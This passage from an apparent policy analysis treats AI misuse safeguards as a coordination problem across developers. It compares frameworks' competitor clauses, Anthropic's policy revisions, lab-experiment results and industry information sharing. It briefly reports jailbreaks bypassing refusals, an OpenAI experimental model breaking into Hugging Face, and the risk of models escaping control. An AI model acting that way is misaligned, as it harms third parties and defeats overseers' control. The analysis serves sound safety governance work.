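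The effect is surprisingly large given that only about 2% of cars had LoJack. One explanation is that thieves often sell to workshops that take cars apart for parts. If a workshop handles 50 stolen cars a year and 2% of them have trackers, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of receiving at least one. The signal then leads the police to the workshop as well as the car. In Los Angeles, LoJack helped the police break up 53 of these workshops.

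In Mexico, Ford installed the LoJack tracking device in certain new models in some states and advertised which ones had it, so thieves could tell which cars were likely to have it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the risk of theft for these cars fell by 48%, but 18% of the reduction reappeared as thefts of the same models in states where they didn't have LoJack. An early draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), estimated that thieves replaced most of the thefts they avoided, so the share is uncertain.

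The formula for the share of harm that a refusal prevents, 1 − d × r, also applies to car theft. If 18% of the thefts that the device appeared to prevent moved elsewhere, d × r is 0.18 and the device actually prevented the other 82%. The share for AI refusals could be much lower, because a Mexican thief had to find a suitable car in another state, whereas an offender refused by one chatbot can open another in seconds.

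Offenders can see refusals, just as they can see an alarm sign and could tell which cars in Mexico had LoJack. Filtering the training data could be less visible, because a model that never learned a procedure may describe it wrongly without the offender noticing. A developer loses some of that advantage if it publicizes the filtering. Moonshot published its filtering results alongside a DeepSeek model's higher hacking score, so any hacker who reads them knows which model to prefer.

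Monitoring AI use is more like LoJack, the car-tracking device, if it can lead to an arrest. In the United States, the arrest rate was three times as high for stolen cars with LoJack as for those without it. If AI companies reported serious offenders to the police, one company's monitoring could deter people from misusing another's model, because users can't tell which companies read their logs or how carefully.

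This deterrent would work only where offenders were unsure whether anyone was watching. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer knows that its developer can't see what they do. Better monitoring of closed models would therefore push some offenders towards private copies, which are like the Ford models sold in states without LoJack. Such monitoring could still deter the many offenders who can't run a large model themselves, provided that the companies they rent from also monitor their customers.

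### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Herd protection works against a worm because the worm has to spread through other people's machines. If 99% of them have the patch, it can't spread, and the last 1% are fairly safe. But an offender can go straight to an unguarded AI model, even if 99 others are guarded, and the other models' refusals don't reduce the help he gets. A guarded model therefore doesn't protect another model's users or victims. A small exception may arise when one model learns from another, since Claude's filters may have limited what Kimi K3 learned about hacking.

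Forged addresses are a better comparison. An attacker can look for a network that lets out packets with forged addresses, and a quarter of the tested networks did, at least in part. If another 10% of networks adopted the check that blocks these packets, he would still have plenty to choose from. An attacker using AI may have fewer capable models to choose from, but each published model can be copied without limit.

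Computers can also become safer after they are sold, unlike published model weights. A patch can reach a computer months later, and its owner eventually throws it away. Conficker infections fell by more than a third a year in a typical country, even though many owners did nothing. Published weights don't improve like this, because nobody has to install a safer version. Old models do fall out of use, mainly because more capable ones replace them, but that doesn't help if the new models' safeguards are also easy to remove.

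Default settings would help less for the same reason. Most operators who let forged packets out are probably careless rather than malicious, so they would leave a default filter on. A small company that builds a customer-service chatbot on an open-weight model would probably also leave on a filter that came with the model. This could prevent accidents and casual misuse, but a determined offender would turn the filter off.

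The advantage of having few companies to persuade carries over only partly from botnets to AI. Very few companies produce the leading open-weight models, even fewer than the 50 ISPs. But the amount of spam depends on the number of infected machines, so cleaning half of them removes roughly half the spam. If half the developers of equally capable open-weight models made their safeguards impossible to remove, offenders could still use the other half's models. To work, an agreement would have to include nearly every developer whose model is capable enough for the offenders' purposes.

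Companies that host open-weight models are more like ISPs. If a few hosts serve most of the offenders who can't run a large model themselves, persuading those hosts to monitor for misuse could prevent much of it. Determined offenders would then look for the AI equivalent of bulletproof hosting, which might be slower, more expensive or less reliable.

The split between who pays and who benefits carries over to AI more directly. Like a network operator that checks outgoing addresses, an AI developer pays for safeguards that mostly protect other people. The results for forged addresses suggest that private warnings and pledges would achieve little by themselves, and that public comparisons would help more but not solve the problem. These comparisons are easier to make for AI because anyone with access to a model can test its refusals, as FAR.AI did for its public leaderboard. Luckie and colleagues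 needed a volunteer inside each network. Monitoring is harder to judge from outside because a tester can't see who reads the logs.

Herd protection still works for the potential targets of AI-assisted attacks. If a criminal uses an unguarded model to write a worm, every hospital that has installed the relevant patch also makes it harder for the worm to reach other hospitals. But a worm that spreads more easily can be stopped only if more machines have the patch. If AI assistance raised the number of machines that each infected machine could infect from four to eight, the share that must have the patch to stop the worm would rise from 75% to 87.5%.

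## How other developers respond to a competitor's weaker safeguards

The estimates so far assume that careful developers keep their safeguards after a careless competitor releases a capable model. In their safety frameworks, several developers have reserved the right not to. These frameworks list the dangerous abilities a company tests for and the safeguards it requires once a model has them. Williams and colleagues counted 13 organisations with a published framework in October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) openly or implicitly considered marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose.

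### What the frameworks allow

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer that created a serious risk by passing, or being about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small.

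OpenAI's first framework had no such exception. The company added one in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics immediately objected. The table compares the wording at four companies.

| Framework | What a competitor's model can change | Conditions in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic may lower the safeguards it requires | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
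| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for the ability in question | Confirm the facts rigorously, don't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Google DeepMind may guard a model's weights less strictly against theft if similar public models have weaker security | None |
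| Meta, February 2025 | A model counts as "critical" only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model | None |

Suppose Meta and another company release equally dangerous models in the same week, and either model would be enough for an attack. Under Meta's rule, its model wouldn't be critical, because the attacker could use the other one. If the other company used the same rule, neither model would be critical. Williams and colleagues couldn't tell how Meta applies the rule in practice.

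Microsoft and Amazon were vaguer. Both compared a model's help with that of existing tools. Microsoft mentioned open-weight models, while Amazon gave internet search as its example.

OpenAI's conditions are the strictest of the six, but a competitor's model can also influence its decisions less visibly. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group judges whether a dangerous model's safeguards are good enough to release it. Among other factors, the group always considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI's promise to announce a change applies only to the special clause, so a competitor's weak safeguards could lower the standard for an ordinary release decision without any announcement.

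### How Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. If the safeguards fell behind, Anthropic would have to pause. It dropped this promise on February 24, 2026. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it did so because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

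Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful one will no longer be able to do useful safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, security good enough to stop very well-resourced thieves is now mostly a recommendation to the industry.

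The new policy is firmer than the old one in one respect. Anthropic now plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against help with known biological and chemical weapons, whatever its competitors do, whereas the old exception would have let it lower them. Anthropic did give up a promise about future models in the February revision, but the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), whose initial reaction to the revision was rather negative, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

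Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else. It also promises to delay them if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that the model is safe. Neither promise applies in a close race with a single careless competitor, the situation that worries Anthropic most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

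Anthropic can also argue that a model's risk is acceptable because competitors' models would pose much of that risk anyway. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report that contains it. The report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation.

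The change also made other promises less credible. One participant in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described the old policy as an explicit commitment and said outsiders should hold the company to it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. In the airline game, a promise could get both airlines to screen their bags only if each believed the other. A promise that a company withdraws when competition increases can't get both companies to adopt safeguards in this way.

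### Whether anyone has used a clause

No company appears to have formally used one of these clauses to weaken a safeguard. OpenAI has promised to announce any such decision, but Google DeepMind's and Meta's clauses include no such promise, so outsiders might never learn that either company had relied on one. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI's most prominent decision under its framework that year was instead to require stronger safeguards for Astra, which September's *Path to Astra* rates as the company's first model with "Critical" hacking ability.

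In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests and whose refusals are easy to bypass. A developer with a closed model of similar ability now has an unusually good opportunity to argue that its own safeguards against hacking achieve little. However, OpenAI's clause may not last long enough to be useful. OpenAI decided in August to rewrite the framework because it no longer fits the systems the company is building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

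Anthropic responded to competition by rewriting its policy instead of using the exception in it. This suggests that such clauses may matter less than they seem to, because a company that can rewrite its own framework at any time doesn't need an exception.

### The argument for lowering safeguards

The reasoning behind the clauses has five steps:

1. A competitor has released a model that is at least as useful for some crime.
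2. The competitor's safeguards are weaker.
3. An offender whom the careful company refuses can get the same help from the competitor.
4. The careful company's safeguards therefore prevent very little harm.
5. Those safeguards cost money, delay releases and annoy honest customers, so the company should relax them.

The logic is sound, but each claim about the competitor is hard to establish. Developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. A company that judges a competitor's model from published scores has less evidence, and the competitor may have exaggerated them.

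Comparing safeguards is harder still, because outsiders can't see how a closed model's developer monitors its users. Simple tests can also make a competitor look safer than it is. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, looked well guarded until FAR.AI's researchers bypassed its refusals. Williams and colleagues worry more that a company will underestimate its competitor's safeguards, because a company that wants to save money has a reason to believe they are weak.

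Even if the company gets all of this right, the claim that an offender can get the same help elsewhere depends on three other conditions.

Many offenders don't know about the weaker model, so a famous company that relaxes its safeguards may help people who would never have found the competitor. A drawback of OpenAI's promise to announce any change is that the announcement would tell offenders that two capable models are now easier to misuse.

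Offenders are more likely to find it easy to switch to a model with weaker safeguards when that model is closed, or when it is open-weight and a hosting company offers it with little vetting of customers, than when they have to run a private copy.

**Offenders gain nothing from using both models.** Williams and colleagues consider this the least likely of the three conditions to hold, citing experiments by Jones and colleagues in which a strong and a weak model together did what neither would do alone. Two equally capable models can also complement each other. Suppose a crime has two steps, and model X succeeds at the first 80% of the time and at the second 30% of the time, while model Y has the opposite strengths. Either model alone completes the whole crime 24% of the time (0.8 × 0.3). If X is already unguarded, relaxing Y's safeguards would let an offender use X for the first step and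 Y for the second, raising the chance of success to 64% (0.8 × 0.8). Y's developer might overlook this and conclude that relaxing its safeguards would change nothing, because both models score 24% on the whole crime.

A refusal prevents a share of harm equal to 1 − d × r. The argument for lowering safeguards holds only if d × r is close to 1, which means nearly all refused offenders would have to move to the other model (d) and do nearly as much harm with it (r). Nobody has measured d or r, so a company that says relaxing its safeguards would not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk is guessing. OpenAI also hasn't defined how large a meaningful increase would be.

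### Harms that add up across developers

The argument does not hold for accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice or worsening a user's mental illness, because these harms grow with the number of users whatever competitors do.

In the earlier example, one developer has 500 million users and harms one in a million of them, while a smaller one has 5 million users and harms ten in a million, for a total of 550 cases. If the larger developer relaxes its safeguards until it harms nine in a million, it is still more protective than its competitor, but the total rises to 4,550. OpenAI's clause wouldn't permit this, because it also forbids a meaningful increase in overall risk and covers only severe harms such as biological attacks. But the example shows that a promise to remain more protective than a competitor provides little protection by itself.

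The clause does cover one danger that adds up in much the same way. OpenAI's framework tracks AI self-improvement, which could produce rapid advances that people can't follow or control. If each weakly guarded model has an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control and causing a catastrophe, two such models bring the total chance to about 2%, and ten to almost 10%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code. A competitor's weaker safeguards would not have excused the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's experimental model, because OpenAI's own model did the harm and no offender was choosing between it and a competitor's.

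### Two ways standards can erode

One developer's weak safeguards can quickly lead others to weaken theirs. Consider a task that all three models in the earlier example can do. C's safeguards fail 95% of the time, B's 5% and A's 2%. Suppose the developers of A and B relax theirs until they fail 90% of the time, which still leaves both models more protective than C. C's developer then improves its safeguards so that they fail only 10% of the time. If A's and B's safeguards had stayed the same, this would have cut an offender's chance of success from 95% to 10%. Instead, he can switch to A or B and succeed 90% of the time, so a regulator has to solve the problem at three companies rather than one.

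OpenAI's condition limits this kind of decline. If all the developers followed it, A and B could approach C's level but not fall below it. But the condition doesn't oblige OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the competitor strengthens its own. If C's model is open-weight, C can't improve the copies people have already downloaded, so A and B could cite those copies as a reason to keep their safeguards weak until better models replace them.

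Standards can also erode gradually, without anyone behaving recklessly. If ten developers each relax a safeguard in a way that raises the total risk by 3%, the total rises by about 34% (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). Each developer sees only a 3% increase because it compares the risk with the level just before its own decision.

A fixed baseline would prevent this. If the developers had agreed to measure from the original level and stop before the increase reached 10%, three of them could have relaxed their safeguards, for a total increase of 9.3%. The fourth would have had to hold back, because relaxing its safeguards too would have raised the total to 12.6%. Someone would have to keep count, because no developer can calculate the total from its own decision alone.

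Some frameworks already use fixed baselines to decide which models are dangerous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU laws, sets a danger level for models that help novices make known biological or chemical weapons, and measures that help against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's definition of a model that could help create novel weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. A competitor's new release can't change either baseline, but both companies can still consider competitors when deciding how much protection a dangerous model needs.

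### Pressure to strengthen safeguards

Companies also have reasons to be more careful than their competitors. Williams and colleagues suggest that a good safety record can attract customers and talented staff, prepare a company for future laws and limit the damage to its reputation after an incident. A company's reputation can suffer when somebody commits a crime with its model, even if a competitor's model would have worked just as well, because news reports name the company whose model was used.

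In 2026, xAI restricted Grok's editing of photographs of real people, even though downloaded models could still make the same pictures. By the logic of the clauses, the availability of those models gave xAI little reason to add the restriction.

OpenAI took much more expensive measures in August, after its model broke into Hugging Face and early tests suggested that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training, put its largest training run on hold and required new monitoring for its most capable models. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed. OpenAI did this without waiting for its competitors to do the same. But the monitoring is mainly meant to catch models that misbehave during training and use, and OpenAI would take most of the blame for another escape. A company may be less willing to spend a fifth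 more on computing to stop crimes that offenders could commit with a competitor's model.

Good safeguards can also spread from one company to another. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that clearly works better than its own and costs about the same. It hasn't promised to delay a release to do so, and the promise doesn't cover expensive safeguards. A developer that makes a good safeguard cheaper may therefore influence its competitors more than one that just spends more.

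The most surprising example is Moonshot, whose open-weight models have done much to shorten the lead time. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", AsiaOne reported. China's government had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before. Moonshot must have filtered the model's training data before the proposal, though it may have expected such rules.

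Moonshot's rule also uses other companies' models as its baseline, and its effect depends on which models count. If closed models count, Moonshot can publish weights with as much hacking ability as the best closed model, even though that model's safeguards keep the ability from many people who would misuse it. Each advance by a careful developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic then raises the limit on what Moonshot may release without effective safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro was well within this limit, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models did much better in AISI's tests.

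The rule is far stricter if only open-weight models count. Moonshot's test results fit this reading, since the unfiltered build would have beaten DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and the filtered model did not. If every open-weight developer followed the stricter rule, the hacking ability available in open-weight models would stop rising. But a single developer that ignored it would raise the limit for the others.

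## Voluntary coordination among developers

Open-weight developers could promise one another to follow a rule like Moonshot's. Whether such promises hold depends partly on how people behave when the least careful member of a group determines the result for everyone. Economists have studied this behavior in laboratory experiments.

### Laboratory groups that depend on the lowest effort

The best-known experiment comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 students repeatedly chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives each player's payment per round as

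$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort)

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned $0.10.

No player could gain by choosing a lower effort than the rest of a group that had reached 7, yet coordination collapsed in all seven large groups. The lowest effort in each group was 1 in every round after the third, and by the tenth round 72% of the players were choosing 1. Pairs who stayed together did far better, with 12 of 14 reaching 7, according to Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*.

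Group size matters so much because of the payments. Suppose players consider only 7 and 1. Choosing 7 earns $0.60 more than choosing 1 if all the others choose 7, and $0.60 less if any of them chooses 1, so 7 pays more on average only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above a half. In a pair, the partner has to be just over 50% likely to choose 7. In a group of 15, each of the 14 others has to be about 95% likely to, since 0.95¹⁴ is about a half. In Weber's figures from several studies, 86% of pairs were at the highest effort by the fifth round, compared with 18% of groups of three and no group of six or more.

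Van Huyck and his colleagues also tried making effort free. By the fifth free round, 96% of the players were choosing 7. When the researchers restored the cost, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds.

Weber tried growing large groups from small ones. Two people played for several rounds, then others joined, nearly always one at a time, until the group had 12 members. In nine groups, newcomers could see the lowest effort from every earlier round. Three of these groups kept a lowest effort of 7 up to 12 members, three had fallen to 1 by then, and three were in between. In three other groups, newcomers knew nothing about the earlier rounds, and all three fell to 1 by the time they had eight members. The five groups that started with 12 members also fell to 1. In a separate experiment, Weber let four managers choose how fast their groups grew. All four added people too fast at first, but two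 started again more slowly and reached 12 members with a lowest effort of 6 or 7.

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, studied groups that had already failed. Four players acted as a firm's employees and chose between 0 and 40 hours of effort, in steps of ten. Each earned

200 − 5 × (own effort) + bonus × (lowest effort)

With a bonus of 6, a player who raises his effort from 0 to 10 loses 50 if anyone else stays at zero and gains only 10 if all the others follow. He can expect to gain only if he thinks each of the others is more than about 94% likely to follow. After ten rounds, 45 of 58 groups had at least one member at zero effort.

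Raising the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 increased the lowest effort in 33 of 48 groups, while groups without a raise didn't improve. Large raises worked no better than small ones. Of the groups that had been at zero, 8 of 14 had all four members reach the maximum after a smaller raise, compared with 7 of 24 after the largest. Brandts and Cooper think the raise worked mainly as a signal for everyone to raise their effort at the same time. When they later cut the bonus from 14 back to 6, effort fell but stayed above its original level.

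This looks inconsistent with the 1990 experiment, where the free rounds left no lasting improvement. But the groups of four were much smaller, and their members could see everyone's effort, whereas the earlier players normally learned only the lowest. In related work, Brandts and Cooper found that recovery was substantially less likely when players were shown only the lowest effort.

### A few leaders and many followers

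These results favour starting with the few developers whose models can do the most dangerous tasks. If three developers faced the payments in the 1990 experiment, each would have to think each of the other two 71% likely to keep a high standard for it to be worth keeping a high standard itself. With thirty developers, that figure rises to about 98%.

A follower enters the group when its model becomes capable enough, whether or not it has agreed to anything. Weber's results suggest that it is more likely to keep the standard if it can see that the leaders have kept it, so leading developers have a reason to publish what they do and how well it works. But open-weight models have been catching up within months, and several developers may arrive together, while Weber's managers did badly when their groups grew that quickly.

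*Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) reports another experiment, in which players could leave their group and merge with others. Large groups with high effort formed in most cases. Leaving helps because it protects careful players from a careless one. AI developers can keep a careless company out of their association, but this doesn't protect the public, because offenders can still use that company's model.

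Coordination was also easier in these experiments than in the AI industry in one respect. Every player did best when everyone made the maximum effort, so the players lacked only confidence in each other. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm its model causes may prefer weak safeguards even when it trusts its competitors completely. But developers can talk to each other, which most of these players could not do. Weber notes that talking helps small groups coordinate, though large ones still struggle.

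### What developers have agreed to do

Developers already have several voluntary arrangements. None deals directly with altered weights.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Routes it can reduce | Published evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing jailbreaks and other threats | Six members of the Frontier Model Forum | Transfer | General statements, no figures |
| Sharing signs of distillation | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, through the Forum | Use of outputs | None |
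| Testing each other's models, 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Switching, competitors' response | Test results, but no measure of harm prevented |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Competitors' response | Count of published safety frameworks |

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 its members agreed to share three kinds of information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists these as weaknesses in models (including jailbreaks), threats from particular attackers, and dangerous capabilities. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve a filter or write a better test. The Forum's *Progress Update* confirms that they have exchanged whole collections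 of jailbreaks.

The Forum credits this exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no numbers. Its members could measure the effect without revealing any attack. When one member reports a jailbreak, the others could test it on their own models that day and again a month later, and the Forum could publish the two success rates.

In the prompt-injection contest described earlier, attacks that had beaten the most resistant model often worked on the others, but attacks that had beaten a weak model hardly ever worked on the most resistant ones. If jailbreaks behave the same way, a warning from a developer with strong safeguards is most valuable to developers with weaker ones. Many developers with weaker safeguards are outside the Forum, including xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. They depend on whoever finds a jailbreak to share it voluntarily. The Forum planned in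 early 2026 to try sharing information with other leading AI companies.

A warning also does less for an open-weight developer, which can protect only its own hosted service and its next release.

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to spot competitors who were copying their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This information sharing could help against copiers who spread their questions over several companies. It didn't end the copying, since Alibaba's large campaign against Claude ran from May to July, but there might have been more copying without it. Companies can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as harder to stop than direct collection.

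In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some of the filters that are separate from the models switched off. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse than its own models or OpenAI's o3. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) expects joint testing to bring benefits such as a competitor finding weaknesses that a company's own staff have overlooked.

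Testing each other's safeguards could also reduce the pressure on developers to lower standards. A company that wants to relax its own safeguards has a motive to assume that its competitor's are weak, and test results would give it evidence instead. However, the 2025 exercise was only a pilot, and both participants were already among the more careful developers.

The Seoul commitments cover more companies but require less of them. At a summit in South Korea in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, to define the level of risk they would find intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Four more companies signed later. The signatories include the Chinese developers Z.AI (then called Zhipu) and MiniMax, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot.

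Only three companies had published a framework before the summit. Williams and colleagues counted 13 organisations with one by October 2025, eight months after the deadline. The commitments may well have encouraged this growth, but at least seven of the 20 signatories still had no framework. Companies also set their own limits, so a signatory can keep its promise with a permissive framework. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its own promise to pause is hard to reconcile with its Seoul commitment.

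A more demanding arrangement may follow. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). They hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). Their model is FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). FINRA can discipline brokers because the law requires most of them to belong to it, but a developer that dislikes the AI body's standards could leave.

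### Outsiders and secrecy

The most obvious weakness of an agreement is that some developers remain outside it. An agreement can still work for tasks that only members' models can do, such as the attacks that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models can carry out but Kimi K3.1 Pro cannot. In that case, it needs only a few members, and it protects the public until an outsider's model can do the same tasks.

Secrecy is harder to avoid, because a public collection of working jailbreaks would help offenders, but it also makes it hard to see when a member fails to act on a warning. Network operators who let out forged packets responded to public lists but not to private emails. Forum members will probably act on more warnings than those operators did, because they have asked to receive them, but a member that ignores one currently faces no pressure from its customers or the press. The Forum could publish how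 quickly each member fixes a reported weakness without disclosing the weakness.

### Competition law

Competition (antitrust) law restricts agreements between competing companies. Felstead discusses four ways cooperation between AI developers might break it: limiting supply, fixing prices, dividing up the market, and exchanging commercially sensitive information. Even a small chance of prosecution could deter a company from cooperating. In 2024, the American authorities withdrew joint guidelines in which they had acknowledged that competitors sometimes need to collaborate.

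The legal risk of coordinating became more concrete in September 2026, when a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development, possibly harming their paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they can coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

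How much of an obstacle antitrust law poses depends on what the companies want to do together. If Google tells Microsoft about a jailbreak, both remain free to set their own prices and release whatever they like. The Forum's members have been exchanging jailbreaks since 2025 without a special exemption. A joint promise to delay new models is much closer to a classic agreement to limit supply. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

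Competition law is therefore a small obstacle to measures against transfer but a large one to any agreement that slows the leading developers. Slowing them would also do little about most spillovers. If the leaders stopped for six months and open-weight developers didn't, their lead would shrink, and their safeguards would protect the public for a shorter time.

A narrower exemption would fit the problem better. According to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), Senators Banks and Schiff proposed one in July 2026 that would cover only sharing information about threats. It might encourage companies to share more, and it would not protect them if they delayed products together.

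### Whether safety agreements hold back open competitors

Critics suspect that the leading companies' real aim is commercial. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Mills reports similar worries that the companies' proposals would entrench them against smaller rivals.

This suspicion has some basis. Cooperation against distillation protects the public from copies without safeguards, but it also protects OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's sales from cheaper copies, so the companies would want it even if the copies were safe. A standard can also be worded in a way that excludes some developers. For example, developers who publish their model weights cannot comply with a standard that requires every developer to monitor its users.

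A private association has limited power to do this kind of damage because it can't stop an outsider from publishing a model. Its members' interests also differ, and Meta and OpenAI have both published model weights. The danger is greater if governments or large customers later adopt the association's standards as conditions for selling a model.

The companies could answer much of the criticism by writing standards about results. A standard might say that, after a stated amount of effort to remove its safeguards, a model must not give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. A closed developer could meet it with monitoring and filters, and an open-weight developer by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. Some open-weight models would still fail because of what people could do with them, but so would a closed model with poor filters. Including open-weight developers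 and outside researchers in the drafting would make it harder to slip in a requirement that only the leading companies can meet.

### Help for weaker developers

In Heal and Kunreuther's example, two airlines could gain by paying a third to screen its bags. Similarly, leading AI developers could help weaker ones with their safeguards, which can be a much better use of money than improving their own. In the earlier example of three developers, improving C's safeguards prevented far more ordinary misuse than improving A's.

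Sharing works particularly well for safeguards that are expensive to develop and cheap to copy. Suppose a good biology filter costs $5 million to develop and $500,000 to adapt to another company's model. At one small developer, it would prevent $20 million of harm, $2 million of which would fall on the developer itself. That developer won't spend $5 million to build the filter, but it will spend $500,000 to adapt a free copy, even without the threat of a penalty.

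The 1990 experiment suggests that temporary help may not have a lasting effect, because effort collapsed as soon as it stopped being free. A donated filter goes out of date as attackers find ways around it, so its makers would have to keep updating it. Brandts and Cooper's results are more hopeful, because even a modest, temporary incentive can have a lasting effect in small groups whose members can see one another's efforts.

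What is worth sharing depends on how the weaker developer releases its model:

- **Filters** suit developers of closed models and companies that host open-weight ones. They make switching less rewarding for offenders who rely on those services.
- **Tools for filtering training data** suit open-weight developers, especially for biology. The tools need careful handling, because anyone who runs one on public data gets a list of the most dangerous documents in it. Only developers that train their own models from scratch need them, and there are few enough of these to vet.
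- **Testing** suits a developer that doesn't know how dangerous its model would be without its refusals. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss needed specialist data and a training system that few companies have.

A small developer may hesitate to hand an unreleased model to a competitor for testing. A government body such as AISI, or a non-profit such as SecureBio, could test it instead. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 is a partial precedent.

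Paying for all this is a problem. Unlike the airlines, a leading AI developer loses little when an offender uses another developer's model, unless the crime is serious enough to bring regulation on the whole industry. The Frontier Model Forum says in *The AI Security Landscape* that it has allocated more than $10 million in funding since it began. Ten worst-case tests would use up about that much if each had the $1 million budget that OpenAI assumed for its hypothetical attacker.

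Aid can also encourage carelessness if a developer learns that weak safeguards attract money. Giving filters and test results instead of cash reduces this risk, since they have few other uses. But neither form of aid will sway a developer that can afford good safeguards and omits them because its customers prefer a model that never refuses.

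## Laws and government controls

If a developer won't add safeguards even when offered aid, a government can require them, make the developer pay for the resulting harm, or restrict its access to chips and data. But many of the leading open-weight models come from China, where American and European authorities have little power.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. Providers of the most advanced models must reduce the risk that their models contribute to large-scale harm, such as by helping with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that publishing a model's weights doesn't remove this duty.

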